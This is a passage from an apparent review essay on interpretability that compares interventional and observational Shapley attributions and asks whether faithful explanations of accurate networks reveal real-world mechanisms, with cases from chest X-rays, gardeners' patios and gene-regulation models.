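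Someone defending the rival could still use one of Sutter and colleagues' maps to claim that the change from 25 to 30 also changed the network's copy of x. An explanation therefore has to specify where its variables are and how to read them before anyone runs the test. Agreement under interventions doesn't supply this information by itself. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm need not show where the network represents each variable.

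Once the map is fixed, an account that fails an intervention is wrong, even if many other accounts pass. An account that passes correctly describes the network at one level of detail, for the interventions that researchers tried. That is a weaker claim than "this is the mechanism", but Méloux and colleagues note that it may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

Some facts about a network are also definite even if it has many circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports a test of 30 recurrent networks that track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. For every possible set of hidden units, the researchers measured how often copying the set's activations from another input also transferred the odd-or-even state. The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen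 and four in one. A network may have several sets of the smallest size, but that size is an exact fact about the network, and we couldn't learn it from the network's answers because all 30 networks always answer correctly.

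## Should feature attributions follow the model or the data?

Many explanations that people use in practice score a network's inputs instead of describing its internal steps. A *feature* is one input to a model, such as a loan applicant's income, and a *feature attribution* is a score for how much that feature contributed to a particular prediction. If a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 30% and the average risk is 10%, the attributions divide the extra 20 percentage points among the applicant's income, debts and other features.

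Researchers disagree about whether a feature the model never reads should get any credit when it is correlated with one the model does read. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a choice between explaining the model and explaining the data. These aims resemble faithfulness to the model and faithfulness to the domain, but they don't match them exactly.

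### The Shapley value

The most common method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share a team's winnings among its players. Imagine the players joining one at a time, and note how much the winnings rise when player i joins. The player's share, called the *Shapley value*, is the average of that rise over every possible joining order. For n players,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

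Here S is a group of players that excludes i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is what the group wins on its own. The sum covers every such group, and the fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. If a team with no players wins nothing, the shares add up to the full team's winnings.

To apply this to a model, researchers treat the features as players and v(S) as the model's output when only the features in S are known. But a model can't run with inputs missing, so something has to fill the gaps. There are two main options:

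- *Interventional* (or marginal) attribution keeps the known values and draws the others from the data independently of them: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- *Observational* (or conditional) attribution draws the others from cases that share the known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

If we know only that a person is two metres tall, the interventional method tries every weight in the data, including a small child's, while the observational method tries only the weights of people that tall.

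### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

Suppose a model computes f = x₁ and ignores x₂. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. We want to explain the output when x₁ = x₂ = 1. That output is 1 and the average output is 0, so the attributions divide a difference of 1 between the two features.

| Known features | Interventional v | Observational v |
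|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when x₂ is known and x₁ is not. The interventional method draws x₁ without regard to x₂, so the average output stays at 0. The observational method draws x₁ from cases with x₂ = 1, where the correlation raises the average of x₁ to 0.8.

With two features there are two joining orders, so each attribution is the average of two rises:

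- Interventional: x₁ gets [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)]/2 = 1, and x₂ gets [(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)]/2 = 0.
- Observational: x₁ gets [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0.8)]/2 = 0.6, and x₂ gets [(0.8 − 0) + (1 − 1)]/2 = 0.4.

The model doesn't use x₂, but x₂ gets an observational attribution of 0.4 because it carries information about x₁. If we change x₂ to −1, the output is still 1 and the interventional attributions are still 1 and 0, but the observational ones become 1.4 and −0.4. So observational attributions describe how much x₂ would help someone guess the model's output, not how the model responds to x₂.

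### The case for interventional attribution

The popular software package SHAP grew out of a 2017 paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, which defined v(S) observationally. Because that version is hard to compute, they approximated it with the interventional version. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that trying to improve it was a mistake, because the interventional version was the right definition all along.

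They distinguish a real-world feature from the number entered into the algorithm. A person's actual income may be related to their age and education, but anyone can enter a different income and leave the other inputs unchanged. The inputs cause the output, regardless of how the real features affect one another. Averaging over independently drawn values gives exactly the expected output after such an intervention, so calculating it doesn't require knowing the causal relationships among the real features.

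Janzing and colleagues also offer numerical evidence, but it is weaker. For linear models, they took the correct attribution to be βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean. They found that interventional values came closer to this than observational values did. But for a linear model this expression is the interventional value, so the test only measures how far the observational values are from the interventional ones.

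Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object to observational attribution on similar grounds. Researchers often justify Shapley values by a theorem that no other method satisfies a list of reasonable requirements. But the theorem assumes a given v, and each way of filling in missing features produces a different one. Sundararajan and Najmi add a requirement about the model itself, called *Dummy*, that a feature the model doesn't use must get zero credit. Observational attribution can violate this requirement. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. The model used only three of the features, but observational attribution also gave credit to the other seven. Someone checking the model for fairness could therefore wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden feature.

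They also found that observational values are fragile when calculated from real data. Continuous measurements rarely repeat exactly, so there may be no other case with the same value of x₂. In the example above, the average over matching cases would then be the output for the case itself, which is 1. Each feature would get about 0.5, however weakly the two were correlated. Averaging over similar cases helps, but the result then depends on how similar the cases must be.

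Their remedy fills in missing features from one chosen reference input. This satisfies Dummy, but the attributions depend on the reference. They acknowledge that the method can create unrealistic inputs, such as a photograph with some pixels turned black.

### The case for observational attribution

The main objection to interventional attribution is also that it relies on unrealistic inputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, point out that the method combines features from different data points and runs the model on the results. With handwritten digits, this mixes pixels from two digits into an image that resembles neither. Networks can behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data, and this behaviour affects the attributions.

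This objection is weaker if the question is how the model computes. Sometimes only inputs that never occur naturally can show which of two methods the model uses, as with the oscillator whose coefficients and previous position come from different springs. But a researcher chooses those inputs to distinguish particular hypotheses. An interventional attribution averages over many spliced inputs that nobody has examined, and the model's responses to strange inputs can outweigh its responses to ordinary ones.

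Frye and colleagues tested this with 10,000 artificial data points, each with 20 features. In 99% of the points, all the features were close to the same value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were close to the opposite value from the rest. A model learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it gave the five largest attributions to the first five features. Interventional attributions failed in a quarter of cases when the features had very little noise and in two-thirds when they had the most, while observational attributions failed far less often. The errors arose because interventional attributions splice together features from different points, and mixing a point near 0 with a point near 1 creates an artificial outlier.

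The standard in this test comes from how the researchers generated the data, so it reflects why a point is unusual, which is a fact about the domain. The test therefore favours observational attribution by design, much as the linear test favoured interventional attribution. The interventional values may still correctly describe how the program responds to splices.

In their other main experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the entry for sex changes. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate. Its interventional attribution for sex fell to zero, but its observational attributions were similar to the old network's. They conclude that interventional attribution can hide a bias that a network still has.

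The zero correctly describes the new network, because the extra training penalised the response that interventional attribution measures. It doesn't show that the network treats otherwise similar men and women equally, because other entries can act as proxies for sex. A non-zero observational value also doesn't show that the network infers a person's sex. In the worked example, x₂ gets 0.4 from a model that neither uses x₂ nor reconstructs it. An auditor would need to check separately whether the entry for sex affects the output and whether the outputs differ between men and women.

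The disagreement is clearest when two features are always equal. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ then give the same outputs on all real data. For an output of 1, the interventional attributions are 1 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 1 for the second, while the observational ones are 0.5 and 0.5 for both. Frye and colleagues consider it an advantage that models that behave the same on the data get the same explanation. It is a defect if attributions should be faithful to the model, because changing x₁ alone would change the output of only the first model.

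### Is "true to the data" the same as true of the domain?

Observational attributions come from the model's outputs, not from measured outcomes. If the real outcome in the worked example were −x₁, the model f = x₁ would be badly wrong, but its observational attributions would still be 0.6 and 0.4. Observational attributions are therefore informative about the domain only if the model is accurate.

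Frye and colleagues prove that as a model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones, its observational attributions approach a measure of how well each feature predicts the real outcome. They checked this on survey data by predicting whether a person had taken LSD based on their use of ten other drugs. They trained one model on all ten features and a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible subsets, then used the separate models to measure how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the single model's observational attributions. However, a feature can predict an outcome without causing it.

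### Loans and genes

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the two methods depends on the purpose. They support this with one experiment favoring each method.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression (a linear model of the log-odds) on records from the lending site LendingClub to predict whether a borrower would default. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change to get a loan from this model. They therefore ranked each applicant's features by attribution, changed up to ten of them, in that order, to their average values, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much further with the interventional ranking.

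Ranking features by interventional attribution was bound to do at least as well as any other order, because setting a feature to its mean lowers the log-odds by βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is its interventional attribution. The experiment illustrates what these attributions mean, but it doesn't test whether they help real applicants, who can't change their age and may not be able to change their income without changing other things.

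The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The researchers chose 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes affected the response. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. When they ranked the genes by attribution, the observational ranking had found more of the 40 than the interventional ranking at every point in the list. Both did better than a random order, which would put about four of the 40 in the top 100.

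Interventional attribution describes the Lasso model correctly here, but the model leaves out some of the genes that matter. Observational attribution makes up for this by giving credit to correlated genes. It doesn't distinguish genes that affect the response from genes merely correlated with them, but on these data, giving credit to correlated genes helped more than it hurt.

Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the Lasso model with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Interventional attributions of the Elastic Net found more of the right genes than those of the Lasso, and worked about as well as observational attributions of the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds on a laptop, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours. This seems the better approach for a scientist, because the attributions can then be both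 faithful to the model and useful for studying the domain.

A smaller example in the same paper shows that observational attributions depend on which features the researcher includes. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation, but not to the model, it received credit and the other features' attributions shrank.

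They recommend interventional values for most uses of explainable AI, arguing that the aim is usually to explain the model itself.

### The debate up to 2026

Chen, Covert and colleagues also accept both methods in their 2022 review of 24 algorithms, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, one for studying the information a model depends on and the other for studying its functional form. A third family of methods uses a diagram of which features cause which, but researchers seldom have such a diagram.

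The field still hasn't agreed on a default. In February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* said that the most commonly used software implements the interventional version. The same month, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* called the observational version standard. The developers of *shapr* (2025), a software package for observational values, argue that interventional values mislead when features are highly dependent, because the model's output on implausible inputs has little practical relevance.

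Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, writes in September that the choice is "not a settled matter" and that the two methods estimate different quantities. A simulation in the paper is close to the worked example. The model is f = 2x₁ + x₃, and the unused feature x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Gnasso divides up the variance of the model's predictions, which is 5, instead of a single prediction:

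| Feature | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4.00 | 2.72 |
| x₂ (unused) | 0 | 1.28 |
| x₃ | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In 60 repetitions with 500 data points each, the observational method found x₂ significant every time, and the interventional method found it significant in 5% of repetitions, about as often as expected by chance. Gnasso describes the observational result as "a valid statement of model-internal feature use", which can't be right for x₂ because the model doesn't use it. Elsewhere in the paper, Gnasso accurately describes the method as finding which features carry information about the prediction.

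It is also unclear whether either version helps people make decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of Shapley value in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. The results concern plausibility rather than faithfulness. None of the eight reliably improved accuracy. Observational attributions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% compared with no explanation, while accuracy stayed the same. Interventional attributions raised those odds by 11%, which could be chance.

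### Attributions without the model

Every method discussed so far has to run the model on new inputs. Outsiders often can't do this, for example when a company keeps its model private and releases only the model's decisions. *ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) presents a transformer that estimates attributions from a table of inputs and the model's predictions for them.

The transformer learned entirely from artificial examples. For each one, a program drew a random causal diagram, generated a dataset from it, trained a small network on the data and calculated that network's Shapley values. The transformer was trained on hundreds of thousands of these datasets to predict the Shapley values from only the inputs and the network's predictions.

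Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge that this can't recover a particular model's attributions with certainty, because models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values. For example, when x₁ and x₂ are always equal, f = x₁ and f = x₂ give the same table. They therefore describe their target as "true to the data" and as an average over the models that could plausibly have produced the predictions.

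ExplainerPFN's output isn't necessarily the same as observational attribution. Its training answers were calculated with SHAP, which normally uses the interventional version, so ExplainerPFN probably estimates an average of interventional values. When the features are always equal, averaging the two models' values gives 0.5 and 0.5, the same as the observational answer. But in the example with a correlation of 0.8, the predictions in the table match x₁ exactly and differ from x₂. An ideal version of ExplainerPFN would use this difference to return values close to 1 and 0, not the observational answer of 0.6 and 0.4.

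The real version is much less reliable. On 11 public datasets with a random forest as the hidden model, its estimates correlated with the true SHAP values at between 0.098 and 0.897. On four of the datasets it did better than all three rival methods that had learned from ten genuine SHAP explanations of the hidden model. It tends to get the size of attributions wrong and does worse with more features. Fonseca and Stoyanovich recommend it for deciding what to investigate first, and advise checking important findings against the model whenever possible. This seems right, since the estimates would not change if a company replaced its model with one that makes the same predictions from different inputs.

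### What attributions leave out

Of these methods, interventional attribution is arguably the most faithful to the model, but only in describing how inputs affect outputs. It assigns zero to any feature the model ignores. However, a zero doesn't always mean the model ignores the feature. In a linear model, a feature also gets zero when its value is average, even if the model relies on it heavily.

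Janzing and colleagues list a property called *implementation invariance*, which requires two models with the same outputs for every input to get the same attributions. They remark that this is trivial for a method that deals only with functions. Such a method also cannot reveal a model's internal steps. In the example of the network that adds three digits, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the average digit is 4.5. The attributions for (1, 2, 3) are therefore −3.5, −2.5 and −1.5, and the two methods agree because the digits are independent. These numbers are exactly right, and they are the same whether the network adds x and y first or y and z first.

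## Does a faithful explanation of an accurate model tell us about the world?

Someone who trains a network on chest X-rays usually wants to learn about lungs rather than the network. Oh and Jin argue that an explanation of a network doesn't necessarily describe the domain the network models, even when the network's predictions are perfectly accurate and the explanation is perfectly faithful to the network.

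Accuracy tests compare the network's outputs with outcomes in the domain, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the network. A claim about the domain's mechanism also depends on comparing how the network works with how the domain works, and both tests can succeed without that comparison. Stricter versions of the tests don't provide it. For example, a more detailed account of a circuit only adds detail about the network.

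Oh and Jin support this with three cases, in which the network agrees with the domain over a wider range each time.

### Markers on chest X-rays

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups published networks that detected the disease from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what such networks had learned. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built a network typical of those in dozens of studies, made small changes to it, and audited hundreds of versions.

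The networks predicted well on held-out images. The researchers then used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect the output most. Oh and Jin report that the maps highlighted some regions that don't show the disease, including the image's edges and the *laterality markers*, which label the patient's left or right side.

Because a saliency map can be wrong about a network, the researchers also swapped the marker in a positive image with the marker in a negative one. This changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the maps had correctly shown that the networks used the markers.

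The markers predicted the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources. Janizek calls this worst-case confounding and explains, in an article from the University of Washington's Allen School, that it lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology". At new hospitals, where the source no longer predicted the diagnosis, the networks lost about half their performance.

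Swapping the markers changes only the image, so it shows what the network uses but not what the disease does. We know from radiology that a marker on an X-ray has nothing to do with pneumonia. The saliency maps don't show this, because they highlight a marker and a patch of diseased lung in the same way. In a field where nobody yet knows what the disease looks like, a researcher could easily report the equivalent of a marker as a discovery.

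### A confound in every hospital

Testing at new hospitals exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Oh and Jin's second case is a shortcut that works everywhere researchers can test. They give patient positioning for the X-ray as a possible example. In DeGrave and colleagues' study, part of the variation in positioning was consistently related to the diagnosis in both datasets.

One network could detect the disease and another only the positioning. If disease and positioning always go together in the available patients, the two networks make the same predictions and get the same score on every test of accuracy. Adding patients from another hospital would distinguish the networks only if disease and positioning don't always go together there.

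A patient who is ill but positioned like a healthy person could help tell the networks apart. No hospital has such a patient, so researchers have to create the equivalent. They could edit an image to add signs of disease without changing the patient's position, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Editing the image requires some prior knowledge of what the disease looks like, and finding the ward requires some prior knowledge of where position doesn't depend on illness.

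This case counts more against accuracy tests than against explanations. Faithful explanations distinguish the two networks by showing that one uses lung tissue and the other uses positioning, and a radiologist who read the second explanation would distrust that network. But the explanations don't show which feature is part of the disease. Testing that by experiment would require changing the patient instead of the image, for example by moving a healthy person into a sick person's position, which doesn't make them ill.

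### One network and two patios

In the third case there is no confound, and the network matches the domain on every possible input. Oh and Jin imagine two such networks, only one of which follows the same steps as the domain. The problem may be easier to see with one network and two domains.

Suppose two gardeners lay square patios up to ten tiles wide, and the ten-layer squaring network predicts the number of tiles from the width. The first gardener starts in a corner and adds L-shaped borders of 3 tiles, then 5, and so on. The second lays one full row at a time. For a patio three tiles wide, the totals are:

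| | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's running sum | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| First gardener (borders) | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Second gardener (rows) | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The network predicts the final number of tiles perfectly for both gardeners, and "it adds odd numbers" is a faithful explanation of the network. That explanation also correctly describes how the first gardener builds the patio, but not how the second does. The network's accuracy and the explanation's faithfulness are the same in either case, so we can't tell from them which gardener we are dealing with. We could find out by counting the tiles after the second stage.

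A scientist who studied the first gardener this way would believe something true. Oh and Jin argue that this belief would be true only by luck, and so would not be knowledge, because a scientist with exactly the same evidence about the second gardener would believe something false.

Oh and Jin's conclusion is slightly too broad if the inputs include interventions on the domain. Suppose a network correctly predicts what happens to a cell after biologists switch off any one of its genes. The network's accuracy supports causal claims about what each gene affects, though not about the steps in between. Oh and Jin count causal organisation as part of a domain's structure, so accuracy reveals some structure here. They could reply that a researcher has to know which inputs stand for interventions, and that this knowledge doesn't come from the network either.

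### Would a network's success be a miracle?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's no-miracles argument is a more general reason to expect that networks match the world. They also use it to defend explanations of networks. In its traditional form, the argument's conclusion is that our best scientific theories are approximately true and that the things they refer to, such as electrons, are real.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a trained network works like a theory, because it condenses past data and predicts new cases. They conclude that the representations in a very successful network probably correspond to real things, and that its computations are a useful guide to the structure of its task. They expect this correspondence to get closer as networks predict better.

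The second gardener is a counterexample, but the argument only claims that a match is likely. We can use Bayes's theorem to see how likely. Let M mean that the network's structure matches the domain's, and S that the network succeeds on new data. Then

P(M | S) / P(not M | S) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × [P(S | M) / P(S | not M)]

Suppose that 1 in 20 of the networks that training could produce match the domain, and that 80% of those succeed. If only 4% of the others succeed, a successful network has about a 51% chance of matching, but if 40% of them do, the chance falls to about 10%. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that an earlier formal version of the no-miracles argument committed the base-rate fallacy, which here would mean ignoring how rare matching networks are. They refer readers to a version by Dawid and Hartmann that avoids it.

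For neural networks, the bigger problem is that networks whose computation doesn't match the system may succeed quite often. Training selects weights that predict well, regardless of how they do it. Ellipses predict orbits without forces, and Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without the carrying that people learn at school. Success on out-of-distribution data is better evidence of a match, because many shortcuts fail there, as the markers did at new hospitals. But in the third case, even that success doesn't change the odds, because the squaring network was certain to succeed with either gardener.

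The argument works better for weaker conclusions. A network that predicts orbits must contain something that varies with the planet's position, whatever method it uses. *Explaining AI’s successes* (2026) defends a version of the argument which concludes only that successful networks contain *quasi-representations*, states that would count as representations if they were also about something. It discusses the weather-forecasting system GraphCast as an example. The paper presents this version as more plausible than an earlier one that claimed full representations. The weaker conclusion is also easier to reconcile with the third case, because a network can have states that vary with the weather without working as the atmosphere does.

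Freeborn (2026) takes a similar middle position in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. In this view, a system understands a property of its target if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the target, and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks deep-learning systems often meet this standard, but describes their understanding as "symbolically misaligned" with the target. By this standard, the squaring network could understand how many tiles the second gardener needs, even though nothing in it corresponds to a row.

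### Possible and actual mechanisms

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) summarises the philosopher Emily Sullivan's 2022 argument that scientists can learn about the world from a neural network even when they can't see how it works. In her view, the main obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the real system. When link uncertainty is high, the model can offer only a *how-possibly* explanation, which describes a mechanism that might produce the phenomenon. Scientists need further evidence for a *how-actually* explanation, which identifies the mechanism that does produce it.

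"It adds odd numbers" is a how-possibly explanation for both gardeners. Watching a single patio being laid would make it a how-actually explanation for the first gardener, but checking the totals of another thousand patios would not. Sullivan's account therefore handles the third case, as long as the evidence is about the mechanism as well as the predictions. According to Oh and Jin, Sullivan has since argued that networks often rely on relationships very unlike those in their targets, but can still be useful if scientists have a way to interpret facts about the model as claims about the world. Oh and Jin reply that any such interpretation must come from outside the model.

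Oh defends *post-hoc* explanations, which a separate method produces after training, against the criticism that they only approximate the network. Oh argues that science often advances through simplifications, and that approximate explanations can contribute to knowledge if researchers are open about the explanations' limits and test them empirically. The defence draws on Juan Durán's *computational reliabilism*, the view that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can follow its steps.

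Reliability can't resolve the third case, because the network is equally reliable about both gardeners. Oh and Jin (2026) make essentially this point. They accept reliabilism for predictions but reject it for claims about structure. This narrows what Oh's earlier defence can support, although the recommended practice is much the same in both papers. Oh wanted explanations to produce hypotheses that experiments can refute, and Oh and Jin allow them to suggest how-possibly hypotheses.

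Oh and Jin add that a description of a network isn't a serious hypothesis about the domain unless it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or can be tested on the domain itself. The last condition is easy to meet, since most clear explanations suggest some test. Deciding which hypotheses deserve an expensive experiment is harder in practice, and a faithful explanation of an accurate network is a reasonable place to look for such hypotheses.

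### What accurate outputs can establish

A scientist who doesn't need to know the mechanism can learn quite a lot from an accurate network. In a simple physics model, each part stands for something, as m stands for mass. The weights of a neural network usually don't, so Freiesleben and colleagues (2024) suggest studying the behaviour of the whole model using *property descriptors*, which summarise how its outputs relate to its inputs.

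One such summary is the average output over all cases that share a value of some feature. Suppose a network estimates the expected blood pressure of every 60-year-old in a population to within 2 units. The network's average for 60-year-olds must then be within 2 units of the true average, because the average error can't exceed the largest error. We can conclude this without knowing the network's internal steps.

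This passes the third case because it claims nothing about mechanisms. Two perfect predictors with different internal steps give the same averages, and the averages are correct. It also passes the second case, where patients in a certain position have a higher average risk in every available hospital. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the position is part of the disease. Observational Shapley values support similar claims about what predicts what.

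*Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) describes the dominant view among philosophers, which is that a model must represent its target for us to learn from it. This requirement seems too strict for statistical facts like the blood-pressure average, unless accurate outputs are enough for a model to count as representing its target.

### Building the structure in

If designers restrict a network so that it can only work the way the domain does, a faithful explanation of the network should also describe the domain. For example, the graph network for the solar system has to add up equal and opposite forces between pairs of bodies.

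Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of such a network can be true of the domain. But they point out that the restriction is itself a claim about the domain, which the designers made before training. Outside knowledge can also enter through the data, when researchers choose training examples in which a known confound no longer predicts the answer, or through the interpretation, when researchers rely on theory to decide which of a network's features could be mechanisms.

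A restriction also fixes only some of the steps. In the solar-system network, it fixes how the forces combine but not how the edge function calculates each force, so the third case comes up again inside that function. The designers could prevent this by specifying every step, but then nothing about the mechanism would be left to learn.

Oh and Jin are right about where the structure comes from, but assumptions and data together can reveal things that neither could alone. The solar-system network, for example, needed both its assumptions and the data to learn how gravity weakens with distance. A wrong assumption can also make a network's predictions less accurate. A network that can only add up forces between pairs of bodies will predict badly if a third body changes the force between two others. So measuring accuracy can provide evidence against a proposed structure, even though it can't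 prove that one is right.

### Does attention show which genes regulate which?

In biology, researchers could check a claim based on a network's internals against biological experiments. Some genes make proteins that raise or lower the activity of other genes, and biologists want to know which genes regulate which. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on gene activity in millions of individual cells. Attention determines how much one gene's representation contributes to another's, so researchers have treated strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

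*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this with CRISPRi, a technique in which biologists turn down one gene and measure which others change. The main dataset covers more than 640,000 K562 cells, with 2,024 genes turned down. If attention reflects regulation, the genes that Geneformer links most strongly to the one turned down should be the ones that change.

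Kendiukhov measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen gene that changed gets a higher score than a randomly chosen gene that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The table compares attention with two much simpler scores, for K562 cells and for retinal cells called RPE1. (The K562 figure for variance comes from a smaller set of experiments than the other two.)

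| Score | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between the two genes | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the two genes' activity | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the second gene's activity | 0.881 | 0.866 |

Attention did no better than correlation in K562 cells, but it did clearly better in RPE1 cells. In another K562 experiment, in which biologists increased gene activity instead of reducing it, attention did worse than correlation, scoring 0.55 against 0.65.

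The variance result is the most important because a gene's variance is the same whichever other gene the biologists turn down, so it can't contain any information about which gene regulates which. It predicts the results well because some genes change after almost any disturbance. Kendiukhov then combined variance with each gene's average activity and how often the measurements miss it. This gave an AUROC of 0.895, and adding attention lowered it by 0.0004.

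In early layers, attention reflects which proteins interact, and in late layers it reflects known regulatory links. But after Kendiukhov adjusted for the genes' overall activity in the K562 data, attention lost about three-quarters of its above-chance ability to find known links, while correlation lost only about a tenth.

Kendiukhov also ran a less convincing test, switching off some of Geneformer's 324 attention heads. Switching off the 50 heads best at finding known links left the AUROC at 0.701, not significantly below the original 0.704. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones.

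There may be a simpler explanation. The original 0.704 is the score for attention in layer 13. If Kendiukhov was still reading the scores from that layer, nothing later in the network could have changed them, which would explain why the AUROC stayed at exactly 0.704 when every head in layer 14 was off. The best heads for finding known links are probably mostly in late layers, whereas random heads also come from earlier layers that feed into layer 13. The comparison with variance doesn't have this problem.

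The failure here may be in the explanation rather than the network. Attention is only one part of a transformer, and Kendiukhov suggests that the computations useful for predicting these experiments happen elsewhere in the network. The study is good evidence against reading attention as a map of gene regulation, but it isn't a clean test of what a faithful explanation of Geneformer would tell us about cells. Kendiukhov also notes that reducing one gene's expression can change another's expression through several intermediate genes, so predicting the effects isn't the same as finding direct regulators.

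Networks of this kind may also not be accurate enough. *From Observation to Insight* cites a 2025 study by Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, which found that deep-learning models did not yet predict the effects of changing genes better than simple linear models. The inference from network to world starts with an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it, and in that case researchers lack the accurate model.

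Kendiukhov's comparison also gives a practical answer to the question of what good outside evidence consists of, which Oh and Jin leave open. Before reporting a link found inside a network as a discovery about cells, a researcher can check whether the link predicts experimental results better than facts available without the network do.

### Features in protein models

*From Observation to Insight* reports better results for ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. Two studies from 2025 used *sparse autoencoders*, which re-express a network's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of the features correspond to established biological concepts, such as binding sites, where other molecules attach to a protein.

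Biologists identified binding sites without using ESM-2, so this check is independent of the model. It is better evidence than the model's accuracy alone that the features correspond to real parts of proteins. However, it doesn't show that ESM-2 uses the features to make its predictions, or explain how proteins bind.

The check also works only for things biologists already know about. A feature that matches nothing in their databases could mark an undiscovered type of site or be an accident of training. To find out, a biologist could alter the parts of a protein where the feature is active and test whether the protein still functions.
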